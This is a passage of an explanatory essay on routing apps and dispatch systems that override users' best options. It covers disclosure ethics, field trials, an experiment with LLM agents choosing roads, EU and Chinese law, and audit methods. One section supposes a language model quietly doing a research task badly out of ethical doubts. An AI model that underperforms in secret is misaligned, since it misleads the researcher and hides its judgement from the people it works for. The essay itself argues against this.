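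Some overrides stop working even if the system discloses only its general policy. In the original two-road example, nothing is uncertain, so a driver who knows the rule and is told to take the wide road also knows that the narrow one would take 31 minutes. A selfish driver will therefore ignore the advice.

Tavafoghi and colleagues report an exact condition for a model with one predictable road and one uncertain one. Recommendations that selfish drivers will follow can achieve the best split if and only if

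σ² ≥ 2|Δ| − Δ²

where Δ is the average difference in quality between the two roads and σ² is the variance of the uncertain road's quality. One unit of quality is the difference between having a road to oneself and sharing it with every other driver. If one road is better by 0.25 on average, the uncertain road's quality has to vary with a standard deviation of at least 0.66. The more obvious it is which road is better, the more the app has to know that the drivers don't.

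### Kant's test and Sidgwick's secret rules

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rule can be right if it works only in secret. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if its author has to hide it to keep everyone from resisting. In John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choosing principles of justice must likewise assume that everyone will know them.

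The obedience constraint resembles Kant's test, since both ask whether a rule still works once people know it. A detour past a petrol station that pays for the traffic would probably fail both. But the two-road rule also fails the obedience constraint, even though it benefits everyone when drivers take turns. So a rule may fail only because people won't cooperate without a toll or some other incentive. Passing doesn't show that a rule is just either, as Kant recognised, because someone with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide an unjust plan. Patients would still have to use an organ service that published an unfair formula.

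Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he thought it could sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, if secrecy led to better results. It would then also be best to keep fairly quiet about the belief that secrecy can be right. On this view, an app that quietly sends selfish drivers down the wide road does nothing wrong, because it saves the group 1,500 minutes and would save nothing if it published the rule.

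That argument requires the operator to judge correctly that secrecy does more good than harm, and to keep the secret. Operators have a financial interest in that judgement, and the secret is hard to keep when millions of users can compare their routes with a rival app's. Users who discover secret detours that help other drivers will reasonably suspect detours that earn a commission, and may stop following even good advice.

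### Whether drivers accept a slower route when told why

Sidgwick's argument also assumes that people won't cooperate if they know the truth. Researchers have tested this in several experiments by asking drivers to take a slower route to benefit others.

Van Essen (2018), in *The Potential of Social Routing Advice*, sent route advice to 28 commuters in the Dutch city of Enschede over five weeks. On two working days each week, Van Essen advised them to take a detour that added 2 to 7 minutes. Half the drivers got a short message that the route would help reduce congestion. The other half got a fuller explanation of why detours help and the travel times of both routes.

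Drivers took the detour on 31% of the trips for which the app advised it, compared with 3% when it advised their usual route, so the messages made a large difference. But a separate survey had suggested that 57% would comply. Fuller messages also worked better in the survey, while the field experiment found no measurable difference between its two messages. With so few drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both messages gave a reason, so it also doesn't show what drivers would do without one.

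Thirteen drivers explained why they had ignored advice to take the detour. Only three said it was too long, and none said they didn't want to help. Others thought their choice would make no difference, their usual road wasn't busy, or the detour was too busy. An operator might therefore gain more by showing that a detour helps than by hiding how long it takes.

*Achieving social routing via navigation apps* (Vosough and Roncoli, 2024) tested an app that showed drivers both routes and their travel times, which amounts to full decision-level disclosure with an alternative. In a survey, 95% to 98% of people said they would accept some delay. In real traffic, drivers chose the slower route 47% of the time in Helsinki and 62% in Amsterdam, though the Amsterdam figure is based on only 29 route requests. Those who chose it in Helsinki lost 3.7 minutes on average. The slower routes kept cars away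 from schools and residential streets, so the 36 drivers were mainly helping children and residents, and people may be less generous towards other drivers.

People may accept longer delays if they are paid. In the survey, the share willing to lose up to 8 minutes to keep traffic out of residential areas rose from 6% to 33% when the app offered one euro in cash.

A much larger trial in the Amsterdam region in 2015 hid more from its users. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial with in-car travel* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017) describes an app with almost 20,000 users that tried to spread traffic by sometimes recommending routes up to 3 minutes slower. Drivers followed the advice on about half the trips the researchers could evaluate. That figure covers all advice, including recommendations of the fastest route, so it doesn't show that hiding the detours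 made people more willing to take them.

Partial cooperation can still be useful. *Travelers compliance with social routing advice* estimates that full compliance would cut total travel time on its road network by 3.6%, and that half of that saving would require about 30% of travellers to be willing to take a detour. If 31% of drivers agree each time they are asked, an app that needs to divert 2% of trips could ask openly on about 6.5% of all trips.

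Relying on goodwill puts the burden on the people who agree. If the same 31% always say yes, they take detours on 6.5% of their trips and everyone else takes none. *Travelers compliance with social routing advice* also finds that those who cooperate must take longer detours when fewer people do. An operator that relies on goodwill still needs to limit how often it asks each person.

### When AI agents read the message

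People's AI agents may increasingly read such messages, and they can react differently from people. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on a small GPT model repeatedly chose between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes if everyone used it. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes, close to the 60 minutes an even split would give.

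The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same tip and switch. About 96% of the agents avoided the road in the tip and took the other one, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Few did, and the pattern lasted all 100 rounds.

Groups of 20 people who got the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split and averaged 62 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which probably helped keep the split even. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also moved away from the recommended road after the warning, but this added only 3 to 5 minutes to their trips. All the agents had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the recommended road.

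When 15 GPT agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Users who let such an agent choose their route could lose out to those who choose for themselves.

So an operator's honest message can do harm if everyone's agent reads it the same way. Sending it to fewer agents can help. In groups of 20 agents that otherwise saw only the previous day's travel times, warning five of them cut the average trip from 71 to 65 minutes, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. Private recommendations that vary between users would avoid the problem more directly, if the agents follow them.

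### Quietly doing a worse job

A language model can also leave someone worse off by giving them a poorer answer than it could have. For example, a model with ethical doubts about a research task might deliberately do it badly without saying so.

Deliberately giving a researcher a poor result wouldn't be an override, since the model wouldn't be saving a shared resource for other users, but an open refusal would still be better. The researcher could argue with a refusal or use another model, whereas a deliberately poor result might lead them to conclude that a good idea doesn't work.

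The same reasoning applies when a company saves computing time for other users by giving someone a weaker model. A short notice would be enough: "Demand is high, so a smaller model wrote this answer. You can wait about ten minutes for the larger one." Rationing still works with the notice, because a user who waits leaves computing time for others during the busy period.

### What the law requires

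As of December 2026, European and Chinese law gives people some of these rights, but few of the rules would reveal a particular override:

| Law | What people can get | Would it reveal an override? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | The main criteria of a platform's recommender system, and any options for changing them | The rule, if overrides are among the main criteria, but not the single decision |
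| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | On very large platforms, a version of the recommender that doesn't use profiling | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | For fully automated decisions with serious effects, an explanation and safeguards such as human review | Partly, and not for a short detour |
| EU Platform Work Directive | For people who work through apps, an explanation and review of decisions about their work | Yes, if the worker knows which decision to ask about |
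| EU AI Act, Article 86 | For serious decisions based on certain high-risk systems, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Possibly for an ambulance caller, but not for a driver |
| China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms | The basic principles of the algorithm and an off switch, plus an explanation if it has a major effect on the user's rights | The rule, and the single decision only if the effect is major |

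Google Maps is a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, but it is unclear whether a suggested route counts as a recommendation. Even if it does, the operator could comply with Article 27 by adding a few sentences to its terms and conditions, which most drivers won't read. Turning off profiling under Article 38 wouldn't prevent detours, because an app can choose them from current traffic without any information about the driver. It could even make the detours less fair, since an app without a driver's history can't check whether it is someone else's turn to take one.

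The GDPR gives people stronger rights when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice clarified these rights in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used their personal data, and that handing over a complex formula was not enough. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer can see.

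The court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. That kind of explanation works well for a credit score, but an override also depends on other people. A rejected user might learn that a closer deadline would have got them the last slot, but not who needed it more or by how much. The GDPR's right of access might be more useful for detours. If an app records how much time each detour added to a driver's trip, that record is probably personal data and the driver could request a copy, though an operator that keeps no such record would have nothing to provide.

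The Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring disclosure about individual decisions. It covers algorithms that assign work or set pay, and lets workers request an explanation and a human review of a decision. If a ride-hailing driver got a poor trip so that another driver could take a better one, the first driver could ask why. The directive gives no such right to a passenger who waited longer as a result.

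EU countries had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that only four met this deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia have adopted the required laws, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, adds Lithuania. Most of the about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps therefore probably can't yet use these rights under national law.

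Even where the rights apply, workers may not know when to use them. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stay on a platform for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. A freelancer can hardly ask about a job the platform never showed them, though they could ask why it closed their account.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems that set priorities for sending ambulances. A caller who waited while an ambulance stood idle might therefore be entitled to know that the dispatcher was saving it for someone else. The article excludes the Annex III category that contains safety systems for road traffic, and an ordinary navigation app isn't on the list.

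It is not entirely clear when that right starts. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027. Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the delay covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the chapter containing Article 86. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but people may be unable to rely on it until the classification rules take effect on 2 December 2027.

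China's rules, in force since March 2022, explicitly cover algorithms that dispatch workers or vehicles as well as those that recommend content. Operators have to publish the basic principles and main workings of their algorithms, and this should reveal a general policy of overrides. Users can also switch off algorithmic recommendations, but that doesn't much help someone who needs a ride, because an operator can't assign a car without some rule for who gets it.

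## Auditing whether the system makes the tradeoff it promised

A law can require an operator to publish its rule, but somebody still has to check that the software follows it. When a system overrides people's best options, an auditor has to establish that other users gained, that nobody lost more than the cap, that the losses don't keep falling on the same people, and that the overrides aren't there to make money for the operator.

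### A log of the options not taken

Auditors can't answer these questions from ordinary records. A trip history shows only the route a driver took, but an override is a difference between that route and one the driver didn't take. The software therefore has to record both routes, and its predictions for each, when it makes the decision.

Suppose an app's developer has promised that no detour adds more than three minutes to a trip, and that every detour saves other drivers more time than it adds. Here is an invented log of ten trips by four drivers, all on different days. The times are the app's predictions, in minutes.

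| Trip | Driver | Chosen route | Individually best route | Driver's loss | Saving for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 24 | 22 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | B | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 25 | 22 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | C | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | D | 40 | 39 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | A | 26 | 22 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | B | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | A | 24 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | C | 19 | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | D | 39 | 39 | 0 | 0 |

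An auditor can calculate four figures from it:

- *Mean loss*: 13 minutes over ten trips, or 1.3 minutes. Counting only the six trips with a detour, it is 2.2 minutes, so a published average should state which trips it covers.
- *Worst loss*: 4 minutes, on trip 6.
- *Breaches of the cap*: one, also on trip 6.
- *Concentration*: driver A made 40% of the trips and bore 11 of the 13 minutes, or 85% of the loss.

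The detours saved other drivers 26 minutes, twice the time they added, so the app looks good on average. But trip 8 added two minutes to A's drive and saved the others only one. That could be a software error, or the route might pass a petrol station that pays for traffic. The log should also record what the operator earns from each route, to help distinguish between these explanations.

Ten trips are too few to show that the app singles out driver A. If it had picked six of the ten trips at random, there would be a 1 in 14 chance that all four of A's trips were among them. With a hundred trips in the same proportions, that chance would be about 1 in 3 trillion.

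With a longer log, an auditor can check whether the same drivers keep getting detours or some were just unlucky, by ranking drivers on their detours in odd weeks and then counting their detours in even weeks. Suppose everyone makes 500 trips a year and the app diverts one in 50, so the average driver gets five detours in the odd weeks and five in the even weeks. If the detours are random, the tenth of drivers with the most detours in the odd weeks average about nine in those weeks but only five in the even weeks. If the same tenth of drivers take all the detours, they average 50 in each.

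### When the best route is only an estimate

Nobody drove the "best" route on trip 6, so the 22 minutes in the log are the app's estimate. If the app had predicted 23, the log would show no breach. Overestimating the best route by one minute on all of A's trips would cut A's recorded loss from 11 minutes to 7. An operator could introduce such an error on purpose, but it could also arise by accident if the app has little data on roads it rarely recommends.

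Another driver has usually taken the rejected route at about the same time, so the auditor can compare the predicted travel time with that driver's actual time. The app could also let a small random share of the drivers it would normally divert take their best route. If the share is small enough, traffic stays the same, and comparing these drivers with the diverted ones measures the individual loss against the unilateral baseline, in which only one driver's route changes. A similar test would be unacceptable for livers, because giving the organ to a random patient would mean passing over someone else.

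An operator can also make losses look smaller by removing the fastest route from the list before the app compares options. The auditor therefore needs the full list of options, or a separate map to generate it. Sending each log entry to an outside party as soon as the software writes it would keep the operator from editing it later.

### Why testing half the users gives the wrong answer

The savings for other drivers are predictions too, and checking them requires an experiment. Companies normally test a change by giving it to a random half of their users and comparing the two halves, but when those users share a road, the comparison can give the opposite of the right answer.

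In the example of the hundred drivers and two roads, coordinating everyone would save an average of 15 minutes a trip compared with coordinating no one, but comparing coordinated drivers with uncoordinated ones can make coordination look harmful. Suppose the app coordinates only fifty drivers, sending 25 down the wide road and 25 down the narrow one. The other fifty get their individually best route, which is the narrow road. With 75 drivers on it, the narrow road takes 45 minutes. The coordinated drivers average 52.5 minutes and the others 45, so coordination seems to add 7.5 minutes a trip.

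The comparison fails because uncoordinated drivers benefit from the space that coordinated drivers leave free. Statisticians call this *interference*, which *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes as one subject's assignment affecting another's outcomes. The solution is a *switchback experiment*, in which a whole city or market alternates between the two rules, as in the tests by Google, Lyft and DiDi. In the example, drivers would average 45 minutes on coordinated days and 60 on the others, so the experiment would correctly measure a 15-minute difference.

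Switchbacks have their own problem, called *carry-over*. When a ride-hailing company changes its matching rule at noon, its cars are still where the old rule left them. Suppose riders wait six minutes under the old rule and five under a better one. After each switch, waits stay at the previous rule's level for the first hour, move halfway to the other level in the second, and show the full effect from the third. If the company switches every three hours, waits average 5.5 minutes under both rules, so the test detects no improvement. If it switches once a day, the measured difference is 0.875 minutes, close to the true difference of one minute.

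*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) warns that ignoring carry-over can severely understate the benefit of an optimised rule over a greedy one. In its model, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than the cube root of the test's length grows, so halving the error can take eight times as long. The paper proposes discarding the data from a "burn-in" period after each switch. In its example, dropping the first two hours removes the error completely, but this discards two thirds of the data with three-hour periods and only a twelfth with daily ones.

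Longer periods leave fewer switches to compare, so one snowstorm or football final affects the results more. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) adds that a market may change during a long test. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) notes that regular patterns in demand and other changes made at the same time can also distort the results.

An auditor also learns little about any one person from a switchback. In a six-month test with daily switching, a commuter has about 65 working days under each rule. If the trip normally varies by about five minutes from day to day, the auditor can't reliably detect a loss of less than about 1.7 minutes for that commuter. The same people could therefore lose a minute every morning without the auditor noticing, even if the city gains on average. Grouping commuters by neighbourhood would make such a loss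 easier to find.

### Replaying past requests under another rule

An auditor can also *replay* past requests under a different rule. If the app in the log had kept both its promises, it would have skipped the detours on trips 6 and 8. The net saving (the time others saved minus the time the diverted drivers lost) would then have been 11 minutes instead of 13. Adding a limit of three minutes in total per driver would also have ruled out trip 3 and reduced the net saving to 8 minutes. The operator can use the replay to see how much net saving it would give up to protect driver A.

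This addition works because the ten trips were on different days. It fails for the fifty drivers on the wide road in the other example. Each of their log entries would show a loss of 29.4 minutes and a saving of 30 minutes for others, for a net total of only 30 minutes across all fifty. The actual net saving is 1,500 minutes. Adding the entries understates it because each entry compares the app's plan with the same plan with only one exception. The auditor therefore has to replay the whole morning and recalculate travel times as the traffic moves.

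The liver scheme's designers ran this kind of replay when they tested other ranking rules on data from 2013 patients and donors. Any replay assumes people would have made the same requests under the other rule, but drivers who got more detours might have switched to a competitor.

Outsiders can attempt a replay even without the company's logs. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, did this for the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, in the simulations that earlier showed traffic crowding onto fewer roads. They worked in four steps:

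1. They estimated how many people drive between each pair of areas, using GPS data from a sample of private cars.
2. They requested routes for these trips from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, through interfaces that the companies offer to software developers.
3. In a traffic simulator, they gave these routes to some of the drivers. The rest followed the simulator's own fastest route with random changes, to imitate people who know the city imperfectly.
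4. They raised the share of drivers following the app from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each step ten times with different drivers in the two groups.

When everyone followed the app in heavy traffic, drivers used 12% to 14% fewer road segments in Florence than when nobody did, 4% to 7% fewer in Milan and 10% to 14% fewer in Rome. The effect on emissions depended on the city and the app. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut carbon dioxide by 19% to 22% when everyone used them. In Rome, Google Maps cut emissions most when 40% of drivers used it. When everyone did, it raised them by 2%, and Bing Maps raised them by 9%.

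Comparing whole simulations avoids the problem with testing half the users, and starting each run afresh avoids carry-over. The results show how an app's advice affects a city, but not whether the app denies anyone their best route. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that the services optimise each request individually, reasoning that the companies can't force drivers to comply. The researchers also requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and could not have reacted to a live traffic jam.

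An auditor looking for overrides could instead request live routes and check whether the app recommends a slower route than a rival's. But a different route is weak evidence of an override, because the companies use different maps, data and objectives, and the services' routes overlapped by only 76% on average.

### Working out the weights from the choices

An auditor who can see the system's decisions but not its code can try to work out how much weight the system gives each person's time. *Inverse optimisation* does this by finding the weights that would make the chosen actions the best ones.

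Suppose the app suggests a detour whenever

*w* × (minutes others save) > (minutes the driver loses)

where *w* is the weight on other people's minutes. Trip 1 in the log shows that 5*w* is more than 2, so *w* is above 0.4. Trip 6 raises this limit to 0.57. Detours that the app decided against give upper limits, so the log should include them as well. If the app could have diverted driver B on trip 2 at a cost of 3 minutes to save others 4, but didn't, then *w* is below 0.75. The app apparently counts another driver's minute as somewhere between 0.57 and 0.75 of the user's own.

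Trip 8 doesn't fit, because it would require a weight above 2. Now suppose the auditor learns that the detour passed a petrol station that pays the operator €0.50 per driver. Adding a weight *c* for each euro earned gives

*w* + 0.5*c* > 2

This holds with *w* = 0.7 and *c* = 3, where the app would make a driver lose up to three minutes for a euro, and also with *w* = 0.6 and *c* = 5, where the limit is five minutes. But an innocent explanation can fit equally well. If the same detour avoids a street with a school, the app may have chosen it for that reason and not for the money.

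The auditor needs cases in which only one of the two reasons applies, because no number of additional trips past the same school and station would settle the question. The operator could create such cases by suspending the payments at some randomly chosen stations for a month and updating the software to show that those detours no longer earn anything. If the app then stops suggesting those detours, the money was the reason.

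Inverse optimisation can also show whether the app favours paying subscribers, by separately estimating the weight it gives their minutes. The method can recover only relative weights, because multiplying all of them by ten would not change any decision.

### What Uber drivers' own records showed

An audit that Uber didn't invite provides the best evidence of how an average can hide both an operator's gain and some people's losses. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied how Uber paid UK drivers before and after it changed its pricing in 2023. With drivers' permission, the non-profit Worker Info Exchange had used data protection law to request their records from Uber. The 258 drivers in the study had made over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

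Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Under "dynamic pricing", it sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip, and drivers no longer see what the passenger paid. Uber responded to reports that it was taking a much larger share by saying its share had been stable for years.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's share of the fare, mean | 75% | 75% |
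| Driver's share of the fare, median | 75% | 71% |
| Fares minus drivers' pay, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |
| Hourly pay of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after | £18.52 | £17.07 |

The average share per fare supports Uber's claim, yet Uber kept 38% more per hour. Binns and colleagues attribute this to Uber taking a larger share of expensive fares. For example, if a driver gets £9 of a £10 fare and £24 of a £40 fare, the driver's average share is 75%, but the driver has received 66% of the total money.

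Average pay also doesn't show how differently the change affected individual drivers. Of the 114, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in hours worked or years of experience, but the drivers who earned more accepted slightly more of the trips Uber offered.

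The audit doesn't prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed, and drivers who volunteer their records may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. The audit also depended on data that Uber controlled. Records from February 2022 until the new pricing began didn't include the passenger's fare, and the researchers had to match payments to trips by timestamp because the files had no common trip number.

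The audit also doesn't show whether Uber overrode anyone. The researchers analysed what happened on each driver's own trips. To tell whether a driver got a poor trip because a better one went to somebody else, they would have needed a log of the options not taken.

### The audits that EU law requires

The Digital Services Act gives auditors better access than outside researchers have. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and provide all relevant data, including data about their algorithms. So far the auditors have made little use of this access to examine how those algorithms treat people.

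Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reviewed most of the reports that 19 companies published in late 2024. In its audit of YouTube, the accounting firm EY said it gave no opinion or assurance about how the algorithms were designed, run or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in other reports. Holznagel also found little sign of large-scale testing, and several auditors skipped obligations that the European Commission was already investigating.

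The auditors checked the recommender settings that platforms must offer. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares audit reports on four platforms. On YouTube, EY looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings affected them, but didn't measure how much. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and change the settings. KPMG couldn't get enough evidence to determine whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audit period.

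Checks like these could confirm that an app lists "congestion for other drivers" among its main criteria. They wouldn't show whether the app adds one minute to a trip or ten, or whether the same drivers always get the detours.

The second round covered June 2024 to May 2025 for Google. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists 352 audited obligations across five services, including Google Maps, and EY found that Google met 94% of them. EY's one recommendation about how Google Maps describes its recommender concerned the app's community feed, not its routes. EY wanted Google to name "recency" as a criterion for the feed.

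EY's threshold for a serious failure could also exclude overrides. EY generally looked for controls that failed for more than 5% of the period, or for error rates above 5%. Google's traffic experiment rerouted under 2% of trips, so an undisclosed policy on that scale could fall below the numerical threshold even if the same people took every detour. EY could still object, because its threshold also covers important "qualitative" problems.

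Companies choose their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting was more critical of X than the large accounting firms were of their clients. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then hired another auditor, BDO. Across the platforms compared by KPMG (2026), which is itself one of the auditors, negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. Platforms may have fixed their problems, or the audits may have become easier.

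Companies are still publishing the third round of risk reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) identifies child safety and generative AI as major themes. None of the findings described in these reviews concerns whether a platform gave some users a worse result to help others. The law directs auditors towards dangers such as illegal content and harm to children, and a two-minute detour is hard to classify as one of them.

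The rules may change. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the Commission asked the public for evidence on how well the law is working. Drivers' groups and researchers could respond by asking for logs of the options the system did not choose. An auditor would need those logs to find out who lost out using any of the other tests.
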